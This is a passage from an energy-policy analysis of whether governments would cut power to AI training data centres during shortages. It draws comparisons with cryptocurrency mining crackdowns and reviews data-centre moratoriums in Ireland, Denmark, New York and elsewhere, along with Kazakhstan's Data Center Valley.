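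Batteries may be the simplest solution for AI. A 180 megawatt-hour battery would cost $54 million, even at a rather high price of $300 per kilowatt-hour. That is about a third of what the mine cost to build, but less than 2% of the cost of the AI site. With the battery, the AI site could run at full speed through the coldest evening. The battery could recharge at night, when the model grid has 150 MW to spare. A battery of that size would not help a country that is short of power because its reservoirs are empty.

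A host is less likely to close an AI site over short peaks in demand if it made flexible power use a condition of connecting the site to the grid. AI sites can do little to help when shortages last for months.

### When thousands of chips pause together

Training can cause sudden swings in load, a problem that mining doesn't create. Mining machines work independently, so their combined load is steady. The chips in a training run work in step, computing, exchanging results and computing again, and they may all wait while the system saves a checkpoint. Meta found that with tens of thousands of chips, a site's load can jump or fall by tens of megawatts in an instant.

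If the 100 MW site dropped to 50 MW whenever its chips paused, the model grid would lose 5% of its load within seconds and then get it back. In an emergency, the first automatic relays to trip in Texas disconnect the same share of load. Generators can't change their output that quickly, so the grid's frequency would rise at each pause and fall when work resumed. On a 50,000 MW grid, the same swing would be 0.1% of the load.

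Training site operators can smooth the swings in power use with batteries, or by running pointless calculations on chips that are waiting. The second method wastes electricity, which would be hard to defend during a shortage. A small grid's operator could reasonably refuse a training site because of the swings alone, even if the grid had enough power for it on average. The swings make closure more likely in places like Kosovo and Abkhazia, but hardly matter in Russia or the United States.

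### Size, building time and hiding places

A mining industry can grow through small setups on people's balconies. Many commercial mines are small too. According to an industry report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the American company Marathon puts containers of about 10 MW beside sources of electricity that nobody else can use.

A Gartner analyst told Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, that data centres used to draw 10 to 25 MW. Newer ones draw 100 MW, some reach 2,000 MW, and one planned in Louisiana would draw 5,000 MW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found in September 2026 that the power record for a single site was doubling every ten months. The 100 MW site in this example is already too small for the most advanced training runs.

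Many of the places that took in miners could not supply a 1,000 MW training site, even if they allowed it. Such a site would draw over four-fifths as much power as Kosovo's peak demand in December 2021 and about four times Abkhazia's average load. Larger hosts such as Kazakhstan could supply one, but they would have to plan for it. The developer would first have to request a connection, so the utility could refuse before any household lost power. Miners in Iran and Abkhazia connected most of their machines without asking permission.

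AI data centers also take longer to build than mining sites. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who include the wait for a power connection, estimate about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Miners moved into Kazakhstan faster than that. The slower pace of AI construction gives a host country time to prepare, but it may not be enough, since new power sources connected in the United States in 2023 had waited an average of five years.

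A miner who loses power can ship the machines elsewhere, as some of Xive's investors did. The owner of the AI site could move the chips, which account for most of its $2.6 billion of computing hardware, but would still need another prepared site with 100 MW. The other $1.2 billion or so is mostly buildings, cooling and electrical equipment that can't be moved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government finds it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in the country. A government has little reason to expel such a company when it could raise the company's taxes or make it pay for a power line. That weak bargaining position may deter cautious developers from building there at all.

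An AI training site would be too conspicuous to hide. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large American data centres from satellite images and permits, and an electricity company would know exactly which supply to cut. The fifth premise, that a restriction takes hold and lasts, failed in Iran and Abkhazia largely because inspectors couldn't find the miners or wouldn't act against them. If a government did decide to close an AI site, the closure would probably work for as long as the government wanted.

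### A power station for the data centre

Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly have begun generating their own electricity. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee has about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of on-site generation in Ohio. An analysis cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that developers expect to use on-site power at about 30% of planned American data centres. Governments have no reason to cut off a site during a blackout if it never draws on the public grid, as is the case for Kazakh miners who run on gas at oil fields.

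AI can afford this much more easily than mining can. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if turbines cost twice as much, a 100 MW AI site worth roughly $10 billion would lose $168 million of its value. That loss is more than the whole mine cost. If the price of natural gas doubled, the site would lose only about $20 million.

Turbines for on-site generation are hard to get. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028, and large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, though smaller ones come sooner. On-site electricity also costs more than grid power in most places, and the site needs spare generators or batteries because it has no grid backup. Most operators therefore plan to use their turbines only until the grid can supply them. If they do switch, the host still has to supply the site's full load, but a few years later.

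A data centre that generates its own power can also shift the shortage from electricity to fuel. In Iran, a gas-fired data centre would compete for gas in winter with power stations that already run short of it. Self-generation works best where gas is plentiful or where producers would otherwise burn it off.

A company can also pay someone else to build new supply. Under a power purchase agreement, it promises to buy a new wind or solar farm's output for years, which helps the builder borrow. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that the largest data centre operators signed about half of all corporate agreements for clean power in 2025. These contracts add supply over the year, but a solar farm produces nothing on the January evening when the model grid runs short.

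On balance, dedicated generation makes closure less likely, and it protects neighbours more than any other option available to AI. It helps least in a small refuge that has no gas of its own and no priority with turbine makers.

### What the host gets

Miners using at most 1,300 MW paid Kazakhstan about $50 million in taxes for 2025. An AI site can pay much more per megawatt. If a host charged the 100 MW site 10 cents per kWh instead of 5, it would collect an extra $44 million a year, nearly as much as all those miners paid in taxes.

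Governments often offer data centres tax cuts. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators serving customers abroad. Typical incentives from American states are worth $338 million over the life of a 100 MW site, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They think subsidising electricity for data centres would probably waste public money, because a site that can get power will be profitable anyway. A government that competes for AI this way may get as bad a bargain as Abkhazia did with its miners.

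Construction brings work for a year or two, but a finished AI training site employs few people for its size. Domestic computing may matter more to a government than the jobs. The government can use the site for military or scientific work without depending on a foreign supplier, and hosting it may bring some influence over the AI rules that others write. Officials also like to announce AI projects, but not basement mining operations.

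A refuge would get less of this than a large US ally would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a foreign company's data centre remains largely foreign infrastructure, and that the host doesn't automatically control the models trained there. A developer who came to escape regulation would be especially unwilling to share that control. The host might get electricity payments and some taxes, which is only somewhat better than what miners offered.

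### Households bear the shortage either way

The best argument for treating AI training like mining is that both take the same power from people who are left without heating. The higher value of AI's output doesn't heat their homes, and they are less likely to benefit from it if the owner and customers live abroad. Where the utility sells power at market prices instead of rationing it, the shortage raises residents' bills. AI companies can outbid everyone else, so AI training could raise those bills more than mining would.

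American opinion suggests that people won't make an exception for AI. Korolov reported an Embold Research survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centre construction in their area, up from 42% a year before. Energy costs were the main complaint. Researchers at four universities projected that data centres would raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by up to 57% in some states. Axios reported that many communities already blamed data centres for rising prices.

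The survey is stronger evidence for the third premise, that the public blames the load, than anything from Kazakhstan or Kosovo, where people mostly blamed someone other than the miners. It comes from a rich country with few blackouts, so the anger might be worse where blackouts are common. But most data centres do other work besides training, and the survey asked about building new sites nearby, not about cutting off existing ones. Americans can also object through local hearings and elections, while people in Iran have fewer ways to make their government listen.

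### AI can pay more, and governments want it

The best argument against the analogy is that a host country can use income from AI companies to protect those households, and has good reason to try. Ethiopia's power company earned about $300 million a year from supplying nearly 1,100 MW to miners. An AI company with median revenue could pay up to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the utility could earn the same income by supplying about 230 MW. It would have about 870 MW left for other customers and could spend part of the income on power lines.

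Governments are also willing to give AI priority. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to prioritise AI infrastructure, and France has identified sites near power stations that can connect almost immediately. Of the countries compared earlier, perhaps only Iran treated mining as a matter of national power, where it helped the state get around sanctions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build more data centres, so they have a reason to stress the benefits, but the governments they describe are also acting on a belief in those benefits.

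This argument has a limit, because Ethiopia's utility cut the miners' supply despite that income. It would be more reluctant to cut off an AI company that paid five times as much per kilowatt-hour. It would also gain less by doing so, since cutting a 230 MW site would save much less water than cutting 1,100 MW of mining. In a bad enough drought, it might still cut the site before it cut homes, and a three-month cut would cost the AI company far more than it cost the miners.

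The two arguments apply to different kinds of country. A large or wealthy country can make AI companies pay for batteries, power lines and generation, and may choose to build despite public anger. A small country with subsidised power and dry winters is least able to accommodate even one site or to make a foreign company pay for what it uses. The analogy with mining is closest there, although such a country is more likely to reject a proposed site than to cut off a finished one.

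## Where AI data centres have been refused power

Several governments and grid operators have already refused power to data centres, so there is direct evidence for AI on the third and fourth premises, about public blame and domestic motives. None of the measures below singles out AI training, and many of the data centres they stopped might have been used for other work, such as streaming films or storing bank records.

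Aaj News' *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom* (2026) lists most of the cases in this table.

| Place | What the authorities stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, mainly around Dublin | New grid connections for data centres | November 2021 to December 2025 | New sites must bring generation |
| Amsterdam | New data centres, and since 2025 expansions too | One year from 2019, then from April 2025 until at least 2030 | Still in force |
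| Netherlands | Very large sites outside two locations | Since 2022 | Still in force, with a way round it |
| Denmark | All new large grid connections | From March 2026, planned for three months | A bill putting most data centres last in the queue |
| New York | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | From July 2026, for about a year | Agencies are drafting conditions |
| Maine | New sites above 20 MW | 18 months, if the bill had passed into law | The governor vetoed it |
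| Monterey Park, California | All data centres | Permanently, from June 2026 | Still in force |

None of these measures disconnected a data centre that was already running.

### Ireland's four-year block

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the electricity system's needs. It said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but its criteria for connections were so demanding that William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium.

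Electricity use by data centres then almost doubled, from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025, or from an average load of about 460 MW to 875 MW. Everyone else's use grew by only 3%, so data centres accounted for four-fifths of the growth in Irish demand during the years when the country was refusing to connect new ones. In 2025 they used 23% of Ireland's electricity, more than all urban households.

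Ireland's data centres could keep growing because the block applied only to new agreements, and many sites already had contracts for more power than they used. The accounting firm KPMG expects much of the growth up to 2034 to come from those sites. The grid operator, EirGrid, forecasts that data centres will use 31% of the country's electricity in that year. Ireland was therefore not a case of closure in the sense used here. A developer arriving in 2022 would have struggled to connect a new site in Dublin, but could have looked for space in an existing one with spare power.

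In December 2025 the regulator, CRU, replaced the block with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, equal to the most it may draw from the grid, and this plant must sell into the wholesale market. Within six years of starting up, the data centre must also get at least 80% of its annual electricity from additional renewable projects in Ireland. Grid companies may still refuse a site where the local network is full. Sites below about 1 MW don't have to provide generation or renewable supply.

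To meet the renewable condition, a site drawing 100 MW all year would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of new renewable supply a year. That would take about 267 MW of new wind farms if they averaged 30% of their maximum output. But the generation condition does more to prevent shortages at peak demand. On the model grid, a 100 MW site that brings 100 MW of dependable generation leaves the 50 MW of spare capacity unchanged. According to KPMG, a large site can't draw its full load until the generating plant is working, and the plant counts only for the output the grid can rely on.

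The regulator won't require data centres that meet these conditions to cut their load in an emergency. Kazakhstan and Texas, by contrast, made sure their grid operators could disconnect large computing sites. An AI developer would probably prefer the Irish terms, because it would lose far more from an interruption than a miner would, and dedicated generation is a small part of the cost of an AI site.

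Meeting the conditions may still be difficult. The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* described a new 110 MW power system that lets a Dublin data centre run without the grid, and reported that developers were building five more. The system can burn biomethane, but that can cost more than natural gas. One data centre executive said having to generate some power locally would make Dublin projects "trickier than people might like to admit". Ireland had strong reasons to reopen anyway, since technology companies account for 13% of its GDP and pay much of its corporation tax.

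EirGrid also wants to change how data centres respond to grid faults. After a brief disturbance, many of them could switch to backup power at once, and EirGrid estimates that the grid could lose more than 1,150 MW of load, about 30% of Ireland's average load in 2025. The proposed rule would require data centres to stay connected through such disturbances and return to 90% of their earlier demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. Unlike the connection policy, it would apply to existing sites as well as new ones.

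### Amsterdam's bar and Microsoft's three towers

Amsterdam first paused data centre development for a year in 2019, when demand from data centres ran into a bottleneck in the power supply. In April 2025 the city imposed a second ban, which will last nearly five years or longer and also stops existing sites from expanding. A developer planning to use a building for ten or twenty years therefore cannot assume that a place will stay open after a restriction ends.

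The national limit on very large sites has been easier to avoid. In January 2026 Microsoft won approval for a project split into three towers, each below the size threshold. Together they could still add as much load to the grid as one large building. Abkhazia's miners did something similar when they split their farms on paper, but Microsoft had no need to hide the split because the authorities had approved it.

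### Denmark's 60-gigawatt queue

On 2 March 2026 Denmark's state-owned grid operator, Energinet, stopped awarding new large connections. The Danish site DOI (2026) reported that the pause would last three months, or until Energinet had a full overview of the demand's effects and found ways to increase capacity. Energinet received 16 applications for connections in 2020 and 124 in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Denmark debates ‘emergency’ energy plan to curb datacentres*. The projects in the queue added up to 60 GW, over eight times the country's peak load of just over 7 GW.

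Data centres made up only part of the requested capacity. Almost half was for battery parks, and more than a tenth was for plants that use electricity to make fuels. Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections* put the data centres at 14 GW, while Computer Weekly gave 15 to 20 GW.

Many of these requests were also speculative. Energinet believes that developers and land speculators reserve capacity in several places and then abandon all but the best one. They have more reason to do this when the grid is nearly full, because a place in the queue is then more valuable. The Danish Energy Agency expects two-thirds of the projects never to go ahead. If the same share of data centre capacity is dropped, about 5 to 7 GW would remain, which could still nearly double the national peak. The industry association forecasts only 1.2 GW for 2030. The Next Web (2026) put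 installed capacity at 398 MW at the start of the year, less than 6% of the peak.

Data centres that didn't yet exist had therefore caused much of the alarm. The state was also to blame. National auditors found that about 70% of grid expansion projects were late, typically by two years, and that the climate ministry had known for three years that the situation was critical. Samira Nawa, who became climate and energy minister in June, nevertheless blamed "foreign datacentres", especially those owned by American technology giants. Kazakhstan's miners complained in 2021 of being blamed in a similar way, and the complaint was partly fair in both countries.

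Energinet tightened its criteria before and after the pause, favouring projects that had planning permits and funding and could reduce their demand at peak times. But it believed existing law did not allow it to rank projects by their purpose, such as by putting a hospital ahead of a data centre. The government therefore proposed an emergency plan with four priority categories, described in Datacenter Forum's *Danish government presents emergency plan for electricity grid* (2026). Critical functions of society come first, followed by electrification and renewable energy, then storage, and finally certain large consumers, initially data centres. A data centre linked to a critical function such as health or defence could move into the first category.

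The government published the bill on 20 August, according to IENE's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026). Parliament still had to consider it, and the aim, according to Enerdata, was for grid companies to apply the new rules to large requests in the autumn. A foreign developer who came to Denmark to avoid another country's rules on training a model would have almost nothing to support an application under such a ranking. The plan describes data centres as typically not tied to a location, which is truer of training than of most other computing.

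Denmark's industry association argued that the government should clear weak projects out of the queue and apply stricter criteria to every sector. That would deal with speculation, but a well-funded 500 MW site would meet the criteria and could still take power that Danish heating and transport will need.

Denmark had looked like an alternative to the older hubs. Computer Weekly noted that the European market was moving north to avoid power constraints in places such as Dublin and Amsterdam. Datacenter Forum reported that Norway has also halted new grid reservations for data centres. Fortune described a similar cycle for miners in 2021, but here each country stopped the new data centres before they had used the power.

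### New York's order

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide data centre moratorium in the United States on 14 July 2026. It stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. Hochul has said it will last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline. It ends when the Department of Public Service completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and local communities.

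The order allows many projects to proceed. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that a project can go ahead if the department had already judged its application complete or if it needs only routine permits. Local governments can still issue their own permits. Sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care are exempt. The firm suggested that developers consider whether they could redesign a project to stay below 50 MW, but Microsoft's approach in the Netherlands would not work because New York counts facilities on the same or adjoining land together.

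Developers don't seem able to avoid the restriction by generating their own electricity either. The threshold depends on how much power a data centre can use, whatever the source, and a large gas-fired plant would normally need its own environmental permits. A developer with turbines has a much better chance of building in Ireland or Denmark, where the limit is grid capacity.

By May 2026, data centres had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 GW, more than 8 GW of it in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). But Hochul justified the order mainly by its benefits to residents. King's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that she said "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise.

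The order also directed the utilities department to consider rules that would replace it. These could require data centres to pay in advance for grid improvements, reduce their use when the grid is tight, and fund new clean generation or batteries. They could also require contributions to an insurance pool, so that if a data centre leaves, other customers don't pay for power lines it no longer needs. In September Hochul announced further requirements on transparency, safety and incident reporting (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*).

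The state legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June, with a one-year moratorium starting at 20 MW. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill would also make large data centres buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and could affect existing facilities. Hughes (2026) reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that the bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision on 2 September. Hodgson Russ considers a veto by the end of the year likely in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

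### Other American states and cities

Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed a moratorium on data centres with support from both parties, and Governor Janet Mills agreed with it in principle. She vetoed it because it had no exception for a data centre that promised investment in the town of Jay. The state had already approved that project, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

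Pressure on Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, grew over several months. Hillsboro, a technology hub, approved a 120-day moratorium on new land-use applications in late July, OPB (2026) reported. Kotek supported local pauses, but the Oregon Governor's Office said the state lacked authority to impose one everywhere. In September, while campaigning for re-election, she backed a statewide moratorium and stopped new requests to use state land until July 2027. She then asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* described as a de facto moratorium.

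Restrictions may have little effect in some places. Amazon began building data centres in eastern Oregon about 15 years ago, and local officials there told OPB (*Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, 2026) that the governor's push was unlikely to slow them. They said this before her request to the environmental regulator, but it fits what happened in Ireland, where a region that already had many sites kept growing.

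After New York's order, AI's supporters feared that other Democratic politicians would follow (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Kotek did, but Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed regulations rather than a pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). In October a state senator in Virginia proposed a three-year moratorium. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres, but most restrictions in force were local.

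Local rules range from temporary pauses to permanent bans. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a 180-day pause in Coweta County, Georgia, and a six-month one in Prince George's County, Maryland. Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned those above 12,500 square feet. Large AI training sites are far bigger than that, so the ban excludes them.

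Monterey Park went furthest when its residents voted in June 2026 to ban data centres from the city permanently, after a backlash against a planned facility. A vote is better evidence of public feeling than an opinion poll, because it has consequences for those who take part. But these voters were reacting to a particular building in one Californian city, and they don't represent the country. The Embold Research survey, in which most Americans opposed local data centre construction, covers far more people, though it can't show how many would accept higher local taxes or fewer jobs to prevent it. Together, the vote, the survey and the number of state bills make it hard to doubt that opposition is widespread.

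### Shortage, bills, water and land

The third premise holds for the United States, although people there blame data centres mainly for higher bills and harm to neighbourhoods, whereas Abkhazians blamed miners for blackouts. Anger over bills can begin much earlier than anger over blackouts, because a utility may charge customers for new lines and power stations years before the grid runs short.

The public seems to have played a smaller part in Ireland and Denmark. Irish regulators responded to warnings about strain on the grid. Energinet announced its pause because of the applications it was receiving, and Danish politicians took up the subject afterwards. As in Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, the people running the grid had enough reason to act without a popular campaign.

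Water can be a reason for restrictions even where electricity is plentiful. *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) cites a moratorium in southern Nevada on evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings. Data centres can use closed cooling systems instead, but these may need much more electricity, so a government that saves water this way could worsen a power shortage. Land is the main concern in the Dutch national rule, which limits where very large sites can be built, and in American towns where residents object to a particular building.

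The fourth premise is well supported in all these places, because the reasons were domestic and no foreign government seems to have demanded any of the restrictions. The nearest thing to outside influence was European Commission guidance recommending stricter terms for the connection queue, which Energinet followed. It doesn't count as outside pressure because it addressed an EU-wide shortage of grid capacity and wasn't aimed at computing.

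### New sites and running sites

The mining crackdowns often targeted machines that were already running, as in Kazakhstan, Iran and Ethiopia. The data centre measures mostly refuse new applicants, though Ireland, New York and probably Denmark replace the refusal with conditions or a queue.

These cases do not show that governments treat AI more gently than mining, because they faced different problems. Ethiopia had too little water in its dams and needed electricity within weeks. Ireland and Denmark were worried about future demand, so they could solve much of their problem by refusing applicants who had not built anything. None of these governments has yet had to decide what to do with a running AI site while homes were losing power. Ireland's promise to spare sites with their own generation suggests that it would try to keep them running, but Ethiopia's power company broke its promises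 to miners.

Refusing new sites may be enough to stop developers from using a place as a refuge from regulation. A developer needs a grid connection or a permit before training anything there, and Denmark's proposed ranking or New York's order could keep it from getting one. But the developer can also go somewhere else, and the high cost of delay is a good reason to do so. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line.

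Ireland, Denmark, the Netherlands and New York are also poor examples of refuges, because they have demanding environmental rules and residents who can object through courts, hearings and elections. They attracted data centres because of their customers, networks, taxes or renewable power. A country with cheap electricity and weak institutions might respond quite differently. It might have no queue for grid connections, or a president who could move a site to the front of it.

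### The dispute over moratoriums

Critics of moratoriums come from across the political spectrum. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by the Brookings researchers Turner Lee and West, argues that governments need to hold the companies accountable, which stopping construction doesn't do by itself. The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "policy sledgehammer" with arbitrary limits that could hold back innovation without solving the resource problems. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) criticises a federal bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that proposes a pause on AI data centres. It argues that blocking buildings is a tempting shortcut, and that the harder task is democratic control over how AI develops.

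Ireland's experience partly supports the critics. Its block did not affect the contracts that let data centres double their electricity use, and the regulator took more than three years to propose a replacement. Jacobin's objection is also hard to answer if the aim is to make AI safer, because a 50 MW limit applies equally to models trained with careful testing and models trained with none, and a developer who finds power elsewhere faces no further checks.

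Supporters reply that a pause gives officials time to write better rules. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* argues that states and their utility regulators need this time to assess the risks. It also argues that they should act together, because a moratorium in one city may push a project into a neighbouring area with weaker protections. A data centre can also raise bills in neighbouring areas, since customers across a whole service area may share the costs of connecting it. A national pause would address both problems within one country, but a developer could still build abroad.

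New York does need time. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University, told Randolph that getting reliable data was the hardest part of regulating these sites, because companies often don't publish how much water and electricity each one uses. Officials could demand that information without stopping construction, but they would then be connecting sites before deciding what to charge them. Ireland found that it is much harder to impose new conditions once a site has a contract.

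A short pause with a definite task could satisfy both sides. The Irish conditions are stricter than anything the regulator could easily have added to existing contracts, and New York's order names the agencies responsible for the study and the new charges. The weakness of New York's order is that it has no deadline. If the study drags on, the order could keep new sites out for years without producing the rules it was meant to prepare.

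## Kazakhstan's AI campus and other cases of building despite shortage

Kazakhstan cut off its registered miners in January 2022 because it was short of electricity. It was still short in January 2026, when President Tokayev announced Data Center Valley, a campus of AI data centres that could eventually draw about as much power as all the country's miners did in 2021. The same government made both decisions about the same grid, so comparing them tests the fourth premise, that a government short of power restricts the load for domestic reasons, better than comparing countries does.

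### What Kazakhstan is building at Ekibastuz

The site is in the northern coal town of Ekibastuz, beside the GRES-1 power station. The government has also set aside 300 MW from the station for large crypto miners. Kazakhtelecom, a state-controlled telecommunications company, is developing the site with Firebird, an American company that builds AI data centres and opened its first large one in Armenia in August.

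The first phase consists of three data centres, all due in 2027. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029*, gives their capacities as 68 MW, 164 MW and 72 MW, 304 MW in total. In early November builders were laying foundations for the first and had finished 70% of the excavation for the second, which is Firebird's. For the next phase, the government has preliminary agreements for 480 MW and is negotiating over another 240 MW, with companies that include Gaw Capital, Boosteroid and China Energy. If all of them build, the campus will reach 1,024 MW, just above the government's target of 1 GW by 2029.

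The plan for the first building has changed several times. In June the prime minister promised parliament 125 MW in the first half of 2027, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan to launch first Data Center Valley facility in H1 2027* (2026). Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region* later gave 50 MW, due in June 2027. By November the figure was 68 MW. Officials may not always be counting the same thing. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions* notes that the announced capacity could mean the whole site or only its servers. If the 304 MW covers only servers, and cooling and other overheads take an eighth of the electricity, as in the earlier example, the first phase would draw nearly 350 MW.

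It is also unclear who will use the campus. Tokayev has said that Amazon and the Emirati company G42 are joining it, but nobody has disclosed what they will do there. Firebird says it has guaranteed contracts, though as of August no major customer had announced one, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Can Kazakhstan Power Its AI Ambitions?* (2026). Orda.kz expects companies to train AI models there and sell computing to customers around the world. The first phase is therefore much more certain than the full gigawatt. The project needed and received an American export authorisation for its technology, so a developer trying to escape US rules would gain little by going there.

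Coal will supply the electricity. At full size the campus could burn more than five million tonnes a year, according to The Times of Central Asia. The operator of the nearby Bogatyr mine plans to raise output from 42 million tonnes in 2024 to more than 56 million by 2032, and the campus would take about a third of that increase. Coal plants don't depend on reservoirs like the ones that a dry year emptied in Ethiopia, but old plants break down, as some did in Kazakhstan and Kosovo in 2021.

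### How large the campus is beside the shortage

Kazakhstan generated 123.1 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and used 124.6, according to figures from the grid operator, KEGOC, in Kemelova (2026), *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*. It imported the missing 1.5 TWh, mainly from Russia. The table compares that gap with the electricity that AI and mining use when they run all year.

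| | Average power | Energy in a year | Share of 2025 generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in 2025 | 170 MW | 1.5 TWh | 1.2% |
| New allocation for large miners | 300 MW | 2.6 TWh | 2.1% |
| Campus, first phase | 304 MW | 2.7 TWh | 2.2% |
| Campus at 1 GW | 1,000 MW | 8.8 TWh | 7.1% |
| All mining, October 2021 | over 1,000 MW | over 8.8 TWh | over 7.1% |

The last row uses KEGOC's estimate of the mining load, which it gave at the time to explain why the country was using more power than it generated. This estimate is slightly higher than the energy ministry's estimate of about 950 MW.

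If nothing else changed, the first phase would nearly triple the 2025 shortfall, and the full campus would make it almost seven times as large. National demand peaked at 17,724 MW on 18 December 2025. The full campus would add 5.6% to that peak, slightly more than the model grid can spare on its coldest evening.

The main difference from 2021 is that the grid operator, KEGOC, has advance notice of the new demand. Mining probably grew by about 675 MW in a single year, and KEGOC didn't know where many of the machines were. The campus would add 304 MW in 2027 and about 350 MW in each of the following two years, all at one known site.

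### Two forecasts for 2029

KEGOC's chairman, Nabi Aitzhanov, expects the deficit to become a surplus in 2028. He told a press briefing on 10 November that spare capacity would reach 2.8 GW by 2029 and about 5 GW by 2035, even with the campus running (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Expects Electricity Surplus Despite Data Center Valley Project, Officials Say*). When a journalist asked whether KEGOC could guarantee that large data centres would not cause outages, he answered that its forecasts already included their load, according to Forbes.kz. But the forecast depends on power stations that don't exist yet.

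The government plans to add 13.3 GW of generating capacity by the end of 2029, including 5.9 GW of renewables. Xinhua's *Kazakhstan to add 13.3 GW of new power generation capacity by 2029* (2026) reports that the energy ministry expects this to cover all demand, including AI, and leave a 20% capacity surplus. The ministry has also presented new coal plants as a way to enable energy-intensive AI infrastructure, according to Argus Media's *Kazakhstan announces new coal-fired energy, AI plans* (2026). Crypto miners, by contrast, had moved to Ekibastuz to use surplus power from existing stations.

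The ministry's capacity balance looks much worse than KEGOC's forecast. The Times of Central Asia reports that the balance shows a surplus of 1,278 MW for 2027 before reserves, but a deficit of 2,366 MW after including the reserve the grid is supposed to hold. The deficit after reserves shrinks to 638 MW in 2029, then grows again.

These forecasts may agree more than they seem to. The 2027 figures imply a required reserve of about 3,640 MW. If the requirement is similar in 2029, the ministry's deficit of 638 MW equals a surplus of about 3,000 MW before reserves, close to the 2,800 MW surplus that KEGOC forecasts. Aitzhanov therefore probably left out the reserve. A grid can run for a long time without its full reserve, but it needs that reserve when large plants go out of service, as they did in October 2021.

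The forecast for annual energy also leaves little room for error. The ministry expects Kazakhstan to generate 162.1 TWh in 2029 and use 144.5 TWh, according to *Kazakhstan Energy Expansion May Not Guarantee a Lasting Surplus* (2026), an opinion article in The Times of Central Asia. That assumes demand will grow by 3.8% a year, as it did in 2025. If the forecast includes a campus using 8.8 TWh, other demand can grow by only about 2.2% a year for the forecast to hold. If it leaves the campus out, the campus would use half of the 17.6 TWh surplus.

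Construction is the greater risk. When The Times of Central Asia asked the energy ministry about the 13 GW, the ministry listed only about 3 GW of projects due between 2026 and 2029. The 2,640 MW GRES-3 plant at Ekibastuz is one of the most important new plants, but its four units are due one after another between 2029 and 2032, and accounts differ on whether construction has properly begun. Tatiana Lanshina of the think tank Agora Energiewende told the newspaper that a system with such old coal plants "cannot be transformed so quickly".

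There are some signs of improvement. Officials say two new units at another Ekibastuz station, GRES-2, are on schedule, and that repairs have reduced the wear on the country's power plants to 52%. S&P Global put the figure for conventional plants at 56.8% in 2024, when more than a third of them were 70% to 90% worn.

The government also left the campus and every other data centre out of its electricity forecast for 2026, but the first building won't open until 2027, when the ministry says it will start counting them. The ministry gave The Times of Central Asia no plan for delays to the power stations. If they are late, the first phase would have to run on existing plants, in a country that already imports electricity. The campus will go through its first full winter in 2027–28, before any unit of GRES-3 is ready.

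### A subsidised price for a customer that could pay more

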